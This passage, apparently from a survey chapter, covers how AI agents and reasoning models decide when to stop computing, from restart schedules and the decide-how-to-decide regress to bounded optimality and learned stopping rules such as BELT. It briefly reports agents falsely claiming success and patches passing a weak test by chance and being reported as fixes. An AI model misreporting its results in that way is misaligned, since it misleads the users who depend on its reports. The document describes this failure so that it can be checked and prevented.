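Growth rates other than doubling do worse. If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches *b*²/(*b* − 1), which has its minimum of 4 at *b* = 2 and is 4.5 at both *b* = 1.5 and *b* = 3. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that no schedule can guarantee a ratio below 4. The guarantee holds only after the first run has finished, and it weakens when the user has to divide the time among several problems.

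A factor of four in time can mean a large or a small loss of quality. With the profile from the budget example, a four-minute run reaches 86% of perfect and a 15-minute run almost 100%. But a user who interrupts just before minute three gets the result of a one-minute run, which is 39% of perfect instead of the 78% a three-minute run would have reached. Two processors in parallel reduce the factor to 2.6, according to Greenwald and Zilberstein. These figures assume that every run starts from scratch, so an agent that can reuse its notes from the shorter runs should do better.

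Doubling also works when there is no deadline and the uncertainty is about the task. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if it gets at least *T* minutes, and nobody knows *T*. The failed attempts take less than 2*T* minutes in total and the successful one takes *T*, so the total is less than three times what it would be if *T* were known. If the task needs five minutes, the attempts take 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 12 minutes. But doubling doesn't determine when to give up. If the task is impossible, the attempts keep getting longer, and if each minute subtracts 0.5 points, a single attempt of more than 20 minutes could subtract more than the 10 points a task is worth.

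In other tasks, an attempt may succeed quickly or take extremely long, depending on whether it happens to start well. Suppose every attempt has an even chance of finishing in one minute and otherwise takes 1,000. Letting the first attempt run to the end takes about 500 minutes on average, while restarting after each minute without success takes an average of two.

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman analysed this problem in 1993. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart after the same fixed time on every attempt. If it is unknown, they recommend a schedule that mixes many short attempts with a few long ones: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, ... In the example, this schedule takes about 2.2 minutes on average, compared with 6.5 for plain doubling, which commits to long attempts too soon. They proved that their schedule takes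 longer than the best fixed-time strategy by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that strategy's average running time, and that no schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can do fundamentally better.

Bai and colleagues' tests showed that an agent's runs on the same task vary enough to make restarts worth considering. A fresh start may also help an agent that has filled its context with failed attempts. But restarting helps only if the new attempt can go differently. A model at temperature zero may make the same choices again, and no number of restarts will solve a task that is beyond the model.

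### What an agent lacks

The usual methods for controlling anytime algorithms assume that the program always has an answer to return, that it can measure how good the answer is, and that the answer doesn't get worse as the program keeps running. All three assumptions can fail for an agent.

A half-finished change to a codebase may not compile, leaving the user worse off than before. Reasoning models have a similar problem if they are stopped before they reach an answer. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, observe that developers usually train these models by rewarding only the final answer under a large, fixed token budget, which doesn't reward having a good answer ready earlier. Their method cuts the reasoning off at varying budgets during training and rewards the answers the model can give at those points. An agent can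 be instructed to work in a similar way, for instance by getting a minimal version working first and then improving it in small steps that each leave the code usable.

Quality is harder to measure, because an agent rarely has a measure as objective as the length of a tour. The share of tests passed is a common substitute, but it can stay at zero until the bug is fixed, and it measures only what the tests cover. The agent's own assessment is a worse substitute, as the false reports of success in *Multi-step SWE* showed.

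Quality can also fall, as when an agent breaks a correct fix with a later edit. To prevent this loss, the agent can save its best version so far. A coding agent, for example, can commit its work whenever its test results improve, and restore that commit if later edits make them worse. After the first usable commit, the user can interrupt at any time and get something that works about as well as anything the agent has produced, as far as the tests can show.

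Saving versions doesn't help until there is something worth saving, and it can't undo actions outside the codebase, such as a sent email. It also doesn't show whether the agent should continue. If the saved version hasn't changed for an hour, the agent could be about to find the bug or hopelessly stuck.

Saving the best version so far doesn't correct a bad measure of quality, and over a long run it can make the consequences worse. The test in the earlier patch example passes 20% of wrong patches. Suppose an agent can't fix the bug but keeps rewriting the patch, and each version has an independent 20% chance of passing. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The agent would save that version as its best and probably report success. A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence of a correct patch as the search gets longer. Checking the saved version with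 a separate test, one not used to choose between versions, would catch most of these false successes.

### An agent with a budget

In *Anytime Verified Agents*, Patel (2026) tries to build an agent that allocates a budget according to expected gains. The user sets limits on tokens, tool calls and verification calls, and a target for the answer's reliability. The quick-start example in the accompanying code, llmsresearch's *Anytime Verified Agents (AVA)* (2026), sets limits of 800 tokens and 20 calls of each type, with a reliability target of 90%.

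A controller estimates how likely the current answer is to be right. The code contains several estimators, including one that uses the model's token probabilities and one that uses how well repeated answers agree. A calibration step then adjusts the raw estimate to match how often answers with that score were correct. Based on the result, the controller can ask the model for more answers, extend the search or verify what it has. Verification has several levels and ends early if the first ones are convincing. One of the verifiers has the model solve the problem again and takes a vote.

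Patel tested the system with GPT-5 and GPT-4o on school and competition mathematics, questions that require combining several facts, and short programming problems. He compared it with fixed-depth search, majority voting over a fixed number of answers, and verifying every time. The adaptive system reached the same levels of reliability with less computation and comparable accuracy.

These tasks suit the method because wrong attempts do no damage and each task has a short answer, so the controller can compare repeated attempts and return the leading answer whenever the budget runs out. Voting still can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. On a six-hour job in a large codebase, two acceptable attempts may differ in thousands of lines, so comparing them would reveal little about whether either is right.

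## Does deciding when to stop need its own stopping rule?

Deciding whether another step of thinking is worth the time and computation also takes time and computation. If an agent should think only when thinking is worthwhile, it should first check whether making that decision is worthwhile, then whether that check is, and so on without end. An agent that followed this requirement literally would never start its task. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the question of when enough thinking has been done "Hamlet's problem". In practice, a program can follow a good stopping rule without first reasoning its way to that rule, but philosophers and computer scientists had to do some work to explain why this is acceptable and what its drawbacks are.

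### A regress with shrinking stakes

In the patch example, a test is worth running when the agent's confidence is between about 23% and 83%. Suppose half of an agent's patches are 70% likely to be right and the other half 95%. Submitting them all untested is worth an average of 6.5 points per patch, testing them all is worth 6.85, and testing only the doubtful half is worth 7.1. So an agent that decides whether to test each patch gains 0.25 points per patch over one that always tests, before any deduction for the effort of deciding. Deciding is worthwhile if that deduction is 0.1 points, but if it is 0.3, the agent does better to test everything without deliberating.

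The agent needs the 0.25 figure to know which of these applies, and finding it takes another calculation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes the general pattern, in which each level of reasoning that an agent adds to limit computation in the level below requires computation of its own.

But there is less to gain at each level. If weighing deducts 0.1 points, the agent earns 7.0 per patch. Deciding better when to weigh could add at most 0.1, because the maximum with this test is 7.1. A further calculation that deducts 0.1 points or more therefore can't raise the agent's net score. The regress remains in principle, since the agent would have to work this out too, but cutting it off early loses few points.

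### Following the series to its end

The statistician Leonard Savage raised the difficulty in 1967. Under expected utility theory, someone betting on a remote digit of pi ought to compute the digit, even if that costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, addresses this question in economics. Economists had begun to model people with limited reasoning ability as choosing imperfect actions but using the best procedure to choose them. This looks inconsistent, because finding the best procedure may be as hard as finding the best action.

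In one of his examples, a person can take either $100 or a payment that is $200 unless a certain 500-digit number is prime, in which case it is nothing. The person knows these terms but not whether the number is prime. They could choose now or try to test the number. They may not know whether their calculator can handle the test, so they could first look for a book of algorithms, but they may be unsure about that too. Each option for resolving an uncertainty brings a new uncertainty with its own options for resolving it.

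Lipman asks whether the list of options is ever complete, in the sense that it already contains every way of resolving the person's uncertainty about the options on it. Adding levels 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is generally not enough. For example, a procedure that investigates something from level 1, then something from level 2, and so on upwards draws on every level. It therefore doesn't belong to any of them, yet it is an option once they all exist. The list needs a further level after all the finite ones, and more after that, numbered by transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past infinity. Lipman proves that the series reaches a complete list if it continues far enough, provided there is some limit, possibly an infinite one, on how many levels a single computation can draw on. The person then takes whichever option seems best, without a separate decision about how to choose, because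 every such decision is already on the list.

The proof shows that economists can assume an optimal choice of procedure without contradicting themselves. It is much less useful to an agent that has to decide when to stop, because it establishes that a complete list exists without showing how to construct one. It also takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. Lipman says explicitly that the economist building the model works through the series, not the person being modeled.

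### Stopping after a few levels

People usually stop after a level or two. Hanti Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, asks what makes that rational. Roughly, he answers that an agent may stop once further deliberation is no longer clearly better than taking one of the available actions. The agent doesn't have to show that stopping is best. For example, an agent that can't tell whether deliberating about a test is worthwhile can run the test. But whether deliberation is clearly better depends on what the agent believes, so an overconfident agent can still retry forever.

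In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the levels of decision with someone saving for retirement, who has to decide how much to save, how to work out that amount, and how to choose a method for working it out. He criticises two common ways of dealing with this series of decisions.

One solution is to call an action rational whenever it results from rational deliberation, as Herbert Simon did. Thorstad puts Lipman's solution in this group because it judges every lower-level choice by whether it follows from the best option on the complete list. Thorstad's counterexample is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Experiments suggest they sense the risk of error, but checking every quick answer would take a lot of effort, so leaving this one unchecked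 may be reasonable. The reasoning that produced the answer was still bad, yet anyone who judges the answer only by the decision not to check it has to say that nothing went wrong.

The other way is to lower the standard. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level people should decide to stop deliberating and take a satisfactory action. *Defeasible Decisions* similarly accepts a less than optimal choice at the highest level. Thorstad replies that satisficing requires decisions about what counts as satisfactory and in what order to look at the options, and people can deliberate about both.

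His own proposal is to judge each level separately, by whether the agent did the best thing available at that level. This doesn't require solving the whole series first. People face only the few levels where they can deliberate, and at a very high level the best thing to do is nothing. Twelfth-order deliberation, he remarks, would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth doing. Even at the levels they do face, people needn't reason explicitly, since a feeling that an answer is wrong can alone prompt a check.

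Thorstad applies the same idea to a remark by the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort it takes. In Thorstad's terms, such a person deliberates rationally but acts irrationally, which is not a paradox because the two judgements concern different things.

Thorstad's proposal seems the most useful of the philosophical replies for anyone evaluating an agent. Suppose a coding agent stops reasoning early and submits a patch that contradicts a file it has read. The patch was a bad choice given what the agent knew, but the stopping rule may still be good if such mistakes are rare and avoiding them would mean rechecking every patch. A developer who judged the rule by that one patch would make the agent think for too long on all the others. The proposal is only a standard for judging stopping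 rules, so somebody still has to come up with the rules themselves.

### Choosing the program instead of the thought

That can be the designer's job. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that programs produce both an agent's actions and its computations, and that designers control programs. Finding the ideal computations for each decision is often harder than the decision itself. So they ask instead which program does best on a given machine in a given range of environments:

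*l*_opt = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

Here *M* is the machine, *L*_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments with their probabilities. *V* is the average utility when the machine runs program *l*, and argmax picks the program with the highest *V*. An agent running that program is "bounded optimal".

Because *V* measures what happens in the world, it includes the effects of delay. A chess program that always found the perfect move would lose on time under tournament rules. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results. If that program does metareasoning, the time this takes already counts against its score. The agent only has to run the program, without having to justify it.

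Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simple machine with several procedures. The designer knows how long each procedure takes (*t*) and the average quality of its answers (*q*), but the machine can't measure the quality of a particular answer. If each second reduces an answer's value by *c*, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*. Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and has an average quality of 0.6, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and has an average quality of 0.8. When *c* is 0.02, the slow procedure has the higher net value, 0.66 compared with 0.56. When *c* is 0.05, the quick one does, 0.50 compared with 0.45. The designer makes this comparison once, so the machine spends no time deciding how long to deliberate.

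When the deadline is unpredictable, running several procedures in a fixed order, from quick and rough to slow and accurate, can be better than running just one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and has to finish with each letter before the next arrives. They chose from 40 neural networks with different running times. At the machine's optimal arrival rate, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

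The designer's information can be slightly wrong without doing much harm. If each procedure, learned from examples, is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the quality estimates are off by at most ε_q, then with high probability the resulting program is within ε + 2ε_q of the best. For example, if ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the program falls short by at most 0.04.

The designer must still decide how long to spend looking for a good program, so the regress moves from the agent to the designer. This is much less expensive, because the designer does the work once and every run benefits. Testing only the doubtful patches gains 0.25 points per patch over testing them all. At $4 a point, that is $1 a patch, so 1,000 patches would justify up to $1,000 of design work, while a single unusual task would justify almost none. The best program also depends on the machine and the environments,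 so a developer who switches to a new model, or whose users bring different tasks, may have to repeat the work.

### How hard the calculation can get

Computing an ideal stopping rule can be hard even for a designer with perfect information. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a hypothetical newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities. Orders arrive by midnight, and the trucks need their routes by 5am. An anytime algorithm can improve any city's routes, and the company knows each city's performance profile exactly.

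With five hours, the company can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all six on the third city. If the company started on the first two cities and then learned that the trucks could leave an hour later, it would already have spent time on the wrong cities.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses problems on which nothing improves during a setup period, and then savings grow steadily up to a ceiling. The company must choose which setup periods to spend time on, which is as hard as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

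The difficulty disappears if every profile is concave, with diminishing returns throughout, because the company can then give each hour to whichever city would gain most from it. Real profiles often aren't concave. Many algorithms have a setup phase, and some speed up again when they switch methods after getting stuck. A coding agent also has a setup phase when it must read an unfamiliar codebase before it can fix anything.

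However, Conitzer and Sandholm note that they proved only a weak form of NP-completeness, which leaves room for methods that are fast when the numbers involved are small. If time comes in whole blocks, a program can find the best way to divide the time for one problem, then for two, and so on, reusing earlier results. With 50 problems and 1,000 blocks, that takes about 25 million simple steps, which is trivial for a computer.

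The problem is harder when an agent is uncertain about what its thinking will reveal. In another of their examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites and has time for two tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, because copper would be worth less than what it already has. If it doesn't, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. Choosing the best first test is NP-hard in general, even when each site allows only one test with two possible results. Sometimes an agent must instead choose among many questions to find out what situation it is in, much as a programmer chooses diagnostics. That problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Conitzer and Sandholm say that they don't intend these results as an argument against metareasoning, but the results do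 show that an agent can't always follow the policy that decision theory recommends.

### Planning while the world moves

Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, consider agents such as a Mars rover that can, at each moment, either act on its current plan or stay put and improve the plan while a sandstorm approaches. They prove that this metareasoning problem, choosing optimally between the two, is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself. If the planner takes *n* steps, the time needed to make the choice grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

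The proof also shows why this is little help, and Lin, Kolobov and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". The proof's method runs the planner until it finishes, records every state the planner passes through, and builds a larger problem that combines those states with the states of the world. The rover would therefore have to finish planning to find out whether it should have started. The method also assumes that the rover knows in advance how its planner will behave. The fixed power can also be large, and even if it were only two, a planner that took a million steps could require a trillion steps of metareasoning. The rover would then have to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, which starts the regress again.

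They replace it with an approximation that takes little computation. Their planner keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action and lowers it as it computes. They assume that the next round of thinking will lower each bound by no more than the last round did, and that the agent will then act. The planner estimates how likely that round is to change the choice of action and how much the change would help. This estimate takes time proportional to the number of actions.

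Lin, Kolobov and colleagues tested the rule on simulated agents crossing a windy grid. The rule beat every fixed amount of planning they tried, including the best in hindsight, when the agent's default plan was about ten times worse than the best possible one. The rule did badly in a world where the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it thought. The agent sometimes thought for too long and got stuck, whereas planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was close to optimal.

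They also tried looking several rounds ahead. In theory this should correct the myopic rule's tendency to stop too early, but the results got worse because each prediction relied on earlier ones and the errors built up. Lookahead's advantage in the coin and patch examples depends on exact probabilities, which an agent working on a real task doesn't have.

### Making the rule pay for itself

All this favours a stopping rule that is worked out beforehand and easy to apply. For example, deriving the rule "Test if your confidence is between 23% and 83%" takes some algebra, but applying it takes one comparison. A lookup table of when a program should check its progress works in the same way. Neither is ideal for every task, but with either one, deciding whether to think takes almost no computation.

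A stopping rule that consists of asking a model can add substantially to the cost of a run. At the prices given earlier, a median step in a coding session costs about 4 cents, of which about 2.4 cents pays for rereading the history. If a developer makes a separate call to the same model after every step to ask whether to continue, the model has to reread that history each time, which adds about 60% to the bill even if the answer is one word. The checks would have to shorten runs by more than a third to save money. Asking after every tenth step adds about 6%. Having the model consider the question within its ordinary reply avoids the second reading, and a few lines of code that look for repeated tool results cost practically nothing.

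A developer can choose between these options by replaying the agent on past tasks with and without each rule, then comparing the value of the results minus the total cost of each run, including the checks. A rule that lowers this net value isn't worth using, even if it stops runs at better moments.

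## Can a model tell when more reasoning will not improve its answer?

A model can partly tell when more reasoning will not improve its answer. A reasoning model's internal states contain enough information about its prospects that a small added program can use them to cut its reasoning on mathematics problems by 40% to 50% without losing accuracy. But the model's confidence in its current answer does not reliably indicate when it should stop, and without intervention a model often continues long after its answer has stopped changing.

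A single reasoning trace, the text a model writes to itself before it answers, is the simplest place to test stopping rules, because an experimenter can cut it off anywhere and ask for an answer. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the model must find Allen's age in ten years, which is 109. Its full trace was 1,060 tokens long. With no reasoning, and also after 128 tokens, the model answered 99, Allen's current age. It answered 112 after 256 tokens and 119 after 384. From 512 tokens on, it answered 109 every time.

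The second half of that trace did not improve the answer, but a rule that stopped as soon as two answers in a row agreed would have returned 99.

### Gains, a plateau and sometimes a decline

Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, cut reasoning traces off at many lengths and recorded the accuracy and length of each response. They describe three stages. In the first, the model has explored too little, and its response is short and often wrong. In the second, accuracy rises unevenly, and the model makes up for missing reasoning by working through more of the problem in its response. In the third, responses are short and accuracy has levelled off.

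Stopping a model's reasoning early can save fewer tokens than it seems to, because the model may then write a longer response. When Wei and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 1,000 tokens on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, its responses took another 5,803 tokens. When they cut it off after 2,000, the responses took 3,563. The later cutoff therefore used about 1,200 fewer tokens overall, and accuracy was 56.7% both times.

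They place the best stopping point at the start of the third stage, usually where the model first commits to a definite answer. After that, it rarely corrects a mistake. On one problem, a Qwen3 model guessed 24 and then reconsidered 16 times without changing its answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a manual check found that most errors arose after the model had reached the right answer.

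One stopping rule tracks how highly the model ranks the marker that ends a reasoning trace among all possible next tokens at each step. It stops the trace when the marker reaches the top five or has stayed near the top for several sentences. Across two years of AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, the rule cut Qwen3-32B's average use from 12,197 tokens to 8,592, so the model was evidently close to stopping well before it normally did. Accuracy went from 72.4% to 73.4%.

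Current models show the same gains and plateaus when users raise the effort setting that most providers now offer. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increases its average on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, using about 2.5 times as many tokens. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's score on a task that involves ranking conflicting instructions rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high effort. But *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at picking the right sense of an English word stayed between 94.4% and 94.9% at every effort level.

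More reasoning can also make answers worse. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns in every model family it studied, and accuracy fell at maximum effort for GPT-5.2 on a programming benchmark and for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning helps little or does harm on questions that depend on knowing facts, probably because a model usually can't work out a fact it never learned.

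In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% right with long traces. In the traces, models identify the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers. When the distraction was snippets of code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, but OpenAI's o3 improved when allowed to reason longer. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy.

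Longer reasoning may not be the cause of these declines, because a model may also reason longer when it is struggling with a question. Gema and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of test. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the other, they took five answers to each question and compared the longer ones with the shorter ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, but it showed no such fall when asked for more reasoning. On logic puzzles, o3-mini's longer answers were worse than its shorter ones, yet it did better when asked to reason more. *Medmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern on medical questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss models wrote longer traces on the questions they got wrong, but raising their reasoning effort improved their results overall.

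The strongest current models seem to put extra reasoning where it is needed. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles and compared how many reasoning tokens they used on the hardest and easiest quarters of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many on the hardest quarter and Claude Fable 5.1 twice as many, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Max used at most 1.07 times as many. But reasoning longer on hard tasks doesn't necessarily mean that a model can identify tasks that more reasoning won't help it solve.

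### Why confidence is the wrong test

The value of computation depends on how much further reasoning would raise the chance of a right answer, but many stopping rules end a trace once the model is confident enough in its current answer. In the invented examples below, a right answer is worth 1 point, and finishing the trace would use tokens worth 0.05 points.

| Question | Chance the answer is right now | Chance it is right at the end | Gain minus cost | Better choice |
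|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 95% | 96% | −0.04 | Stop |
| Within reach | 10% | 70% | +0.55 | Continue |
| Hopeless | 10% | 11% | −0.04 | Stop |
| At risk | 80% | 70% | −0.15 | Stop |

A rule that stops at 90% confidence is right in the first two rows and wrong in the others. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the model is equally unsure about the question it could solve with more reasoning and the one it couldn't. In the last row, further reasoning has a negative value even before counting the compute it uses, because the model may switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This value can't be negative for an agent that interprets its results correctly.

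An experiment by Dong and colleagues comes close to isolating this difference. Their program pauses a trace at up to 14 checkpoints and prompts the model for a provisional answer. A simple classifier then determines whether to stop, based on eight features such as the tokens used so far, the model's confidence, whether the answer has changed, and how often words like "wait" appear. They trained one version of the classifier to predict whether the provisional answer was right, and another to predict whether stopping was safe, meaning that the provisional answer was right or that the final answer would also be wrong. The training labels therefore differ only where both answers are wrong.

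The classifier trained on safe stopping usually saved more tokens than the one trained on correctness. Both could lose at most 5% of questions that full reasoning would have answered correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, a small DeepSeek model got 40% wrong even with full reasoning. There the safe-stopping classifier saved 23.9% of tokens, and the correctness classifier saved 7.6%. On arithmetic word problems with Qwen3-32B, which got almost everything right, they saved 50.6% and 44.2%, respectively. The correctness classifier did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

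Rules that used only one signal, such as confidence or agreement between successive answers, did worse still. In 13 of the 15 combinations, they saved less than a fixed cutoff that ended every trace at the same length. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later correct, so a confidence rule needs a very high threshold to stay within the 5% limit, and it then stops few traces. A fixed cutoff also shortens traces on hopeless questions, where a confidence rule lets the model continue to the end.

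### Training the model to reason less

De Sabbata and colleagues made an early attempt, first posted in 2024, to build the value of computation into the model itself. For a question *x* with the right answer *y*, they reward a trace *z* by

*R* = log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ × (tokens in *z*)

Here π(*y* | *z*, *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer after writing the trace, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability it assigns without one. The difference between their logarithms measures how much the trace helped, and γ is the penalty per token, set at 0.1.

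In each round of training, the model writes four traces for every question. The program scores them, keeps those that score above the average for that question, and fine-tunes the original model on them. The resulting model writes the traces for the next round. De Sabbata and colleagues ran five rounds, starting with 1,024 questions and adding more as they went.

The formula is less closely tied to the theory than it appears. The term for answering without a trace is the same for all four traces, so it cancels when the program compares each with their average. In effect, the program keeps the traces that make the right answer likely in few tokens. It also penalizes length heavily. With γ at 0.1, a trace 20 tokens longer than another scores higher only if it makes the right answer more than seven times as likely.

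The main comparison was with STaR, a similar training method that selects reasoning traces only by whether they reach the right answer. Llama-3.2-3B used 23% fewer tokens than with STaR, and its accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1% on a rescaled measure. The larger Llama-3.1-8B used 32% fewer, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%. On a benchmark outside the training data, both models still used about a third fewer tokens. The 8B model's accuracy there was 36.4%, compared with 40.2% under STaR, a difference within the margin of error.

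Only the smaller model clearly learned to choose when to reason. Under the new reward, it wrote 72 tokens on questions it could answer without reasoning and 145 on the others, compared with 128 and 195 under STaR. The larger model's traces were 36% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones under both methods, so the new reward mostly taught it to write less on all questions.

This reward scores a complete trace using the known answer. While answering a new question, the trained model does not explicitly estimate the value of the next step or later steps. It only follows behavior it learned in training, so changing the token penalty would require retraining. Its traces were also only about 150 tokens long, compared with thousands for the models in the more recent studies.

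### Predicting the outcome separately from the price

One can predict what further reasoning would do before deciding how heavily to penalize it. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) scores each run as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty λ for each token used. At λ = 0.00001, using 100,000 tokens cancels the credit for a right answer. Raising λ changes when the model should stop but not what would happen if it continued, so Ni and colleagues first train a program to predict what would happen and only then apply the penalty.

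Their program, BELT, leaves the reasoning model unchanged and reads its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. To get training data, they interrupted completed traces at regular intervals, asked for an answer each time and graded it. From the hidden states up to any point, BELT learned to predict four things:

- *Now*: whether the answer would be right if the model stopped here.
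- *End*: whether it would be right if the model finished.
- *Later*: whether it would be right at any later point, even if the final answer is wrong.
- *Same*: whether the answer now matches the one the model would finish with.

A hopeless question has low values for *Now*, *End* and *Later*. One within reach has a low *Now* and a high *End*.

In the second step, a simple rule weights each prediction to determine whether to stop. Ni and colleagues choose the weights that give the highest average score over complete recorded runs, including runs in which the rule continues now and stops later. The fitted rule therefore takes into account steps well beyond the next one, unlike the myopic rule. If the token price changes, they only need to refit the weights or move the threshold, which an ordinary processor can do. When tokens are expensive, the fitted rule stops wherever *End* is low compared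 with *Now*, much as it should in theory.

BELT saved 41% of the tokens used by Qwen3-1.7B and 51% of those used by OLMo-3-7B-Think, another open model, with no loss of accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems it had not been trained on. Allowing accuracy to fall by one percentage point raised the savings to 46% and 54%. With OLMo, a rule that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer could save only 1.6% within the same one-point loss. At half the usual number of tokens, BELT's recommended version answered 79.0% of problems correctly, compared with 78.6% for full reasoning and 65.8% for a fixed limit.

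The contribution of each prediction is less clear. A rule that used only *Now* and the length of the trace saved 9 to 17 percentage points less than BELT, which supports the idea that confidence alone isn't enough. But once *Now* and *End* were available, *Later* raised the savings by only about two points, and *Same* improved the score by less than 0.01 at every price.

Separating the two steps also made training work better. When Ni and colleagues trained the same program directly on the score, it learned either to always stop at once or to never stop. A rule that always stops at once never reaches later points in a trace, so it gets almost no signal that continuing might have been better. Another method, OS-Pruner, trains on the score successfully, but it needs a separate controller for each penalty on further reasoning. With OLMo, OS-Pruner took about 55 times as much computing time as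 BELT to cover five penalties.

Although BELT was trained only on mathematics, it also worked on programming problems and on the reasoning a model does before each move in text games. In ScienceWorld, it removed 85% of that reasoning without lowering the score. In ALFWorld, where reasoning raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, the best version of BELT could remove only about 20% before success began to fall. Using BELT requires access to the model's hidden states, which companies that sell closed models don't normally provide.

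### Giving up on a hopeless question

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on reasoning traces that are going badly. It assumes that the user has a fallback, such as a person or a stronger model, and gives that fallback a value between 0 and 1, where a right answer is worth 1. After every token, a small program reads the model's hidden states and estimates the chance that the finished answer will be right. If that chance drops below the fallback's value, the model quits without answering.

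This estimate covers the rest of the trace but assumes that the model will have no later chance to quit, so the rule can quit too early. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5 and the model's chance of success is 45%, but the next few lines will reveal whether its approach works, moving that chance to either 90% or zero. Under the rule, the model quits now and gets 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.7, because half the time the model continues with a 90% chance of success and half the time it takes the fallback. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting". They prove that their rule is optimal only for a model that already reasons as well as any model could. For other models, they show that it is at least as good as never quitting.

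Microsoft's small Phi-3 model normally gets 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench right. When the rule made it quit on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model, accuracy rose from 43% to 91% with the rule, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method. On average, the rule stopped the model in the first half of its response. Deciding before the model had written anything saved more tokens but was worse at identifying the questions it would get wrong.

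Those accuracy figures count only the questions the model answered, so they leave out the correct answers it lost by quitting. Phi-3 got 64% right on the tenth of problems it answered, which is 6.4% of all problems, compared with 16% without quitting. On the easier word problems, the models got 87% to 88% right without quitting. When the rule was set to quit on a tenth of the questions, 92% of the remaining answers were right, or about 83% of all questions. The models would therefore have correctly answered four or five of every ten questions the rule abandoned. Whether quitting is worthwhile depends on how good the fallback is.

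The rule also doesn't count token use against continuing, so it never stops a trace that is going well, even if the problem is already solved. It doesn't account for how close the model is to finishing either, though Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a nearly solved question is worth continuing even at moderate confidence, because little work remains.

### Setting an acceptable error rate

A user may find it easier to say how many errors are acceptable than to put a price on a token. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, build a stopping rule from that number. It has two thresholds. The upper one stops the trace when the model is confident enough. The lower one stops it when confidence is not rising fast enough, and it climbs as the trace gets longer. For a budget of *B* tokens, after ω tokens, it is

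λ₋ = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + *e*^(−*c*(ω − *sB*)))

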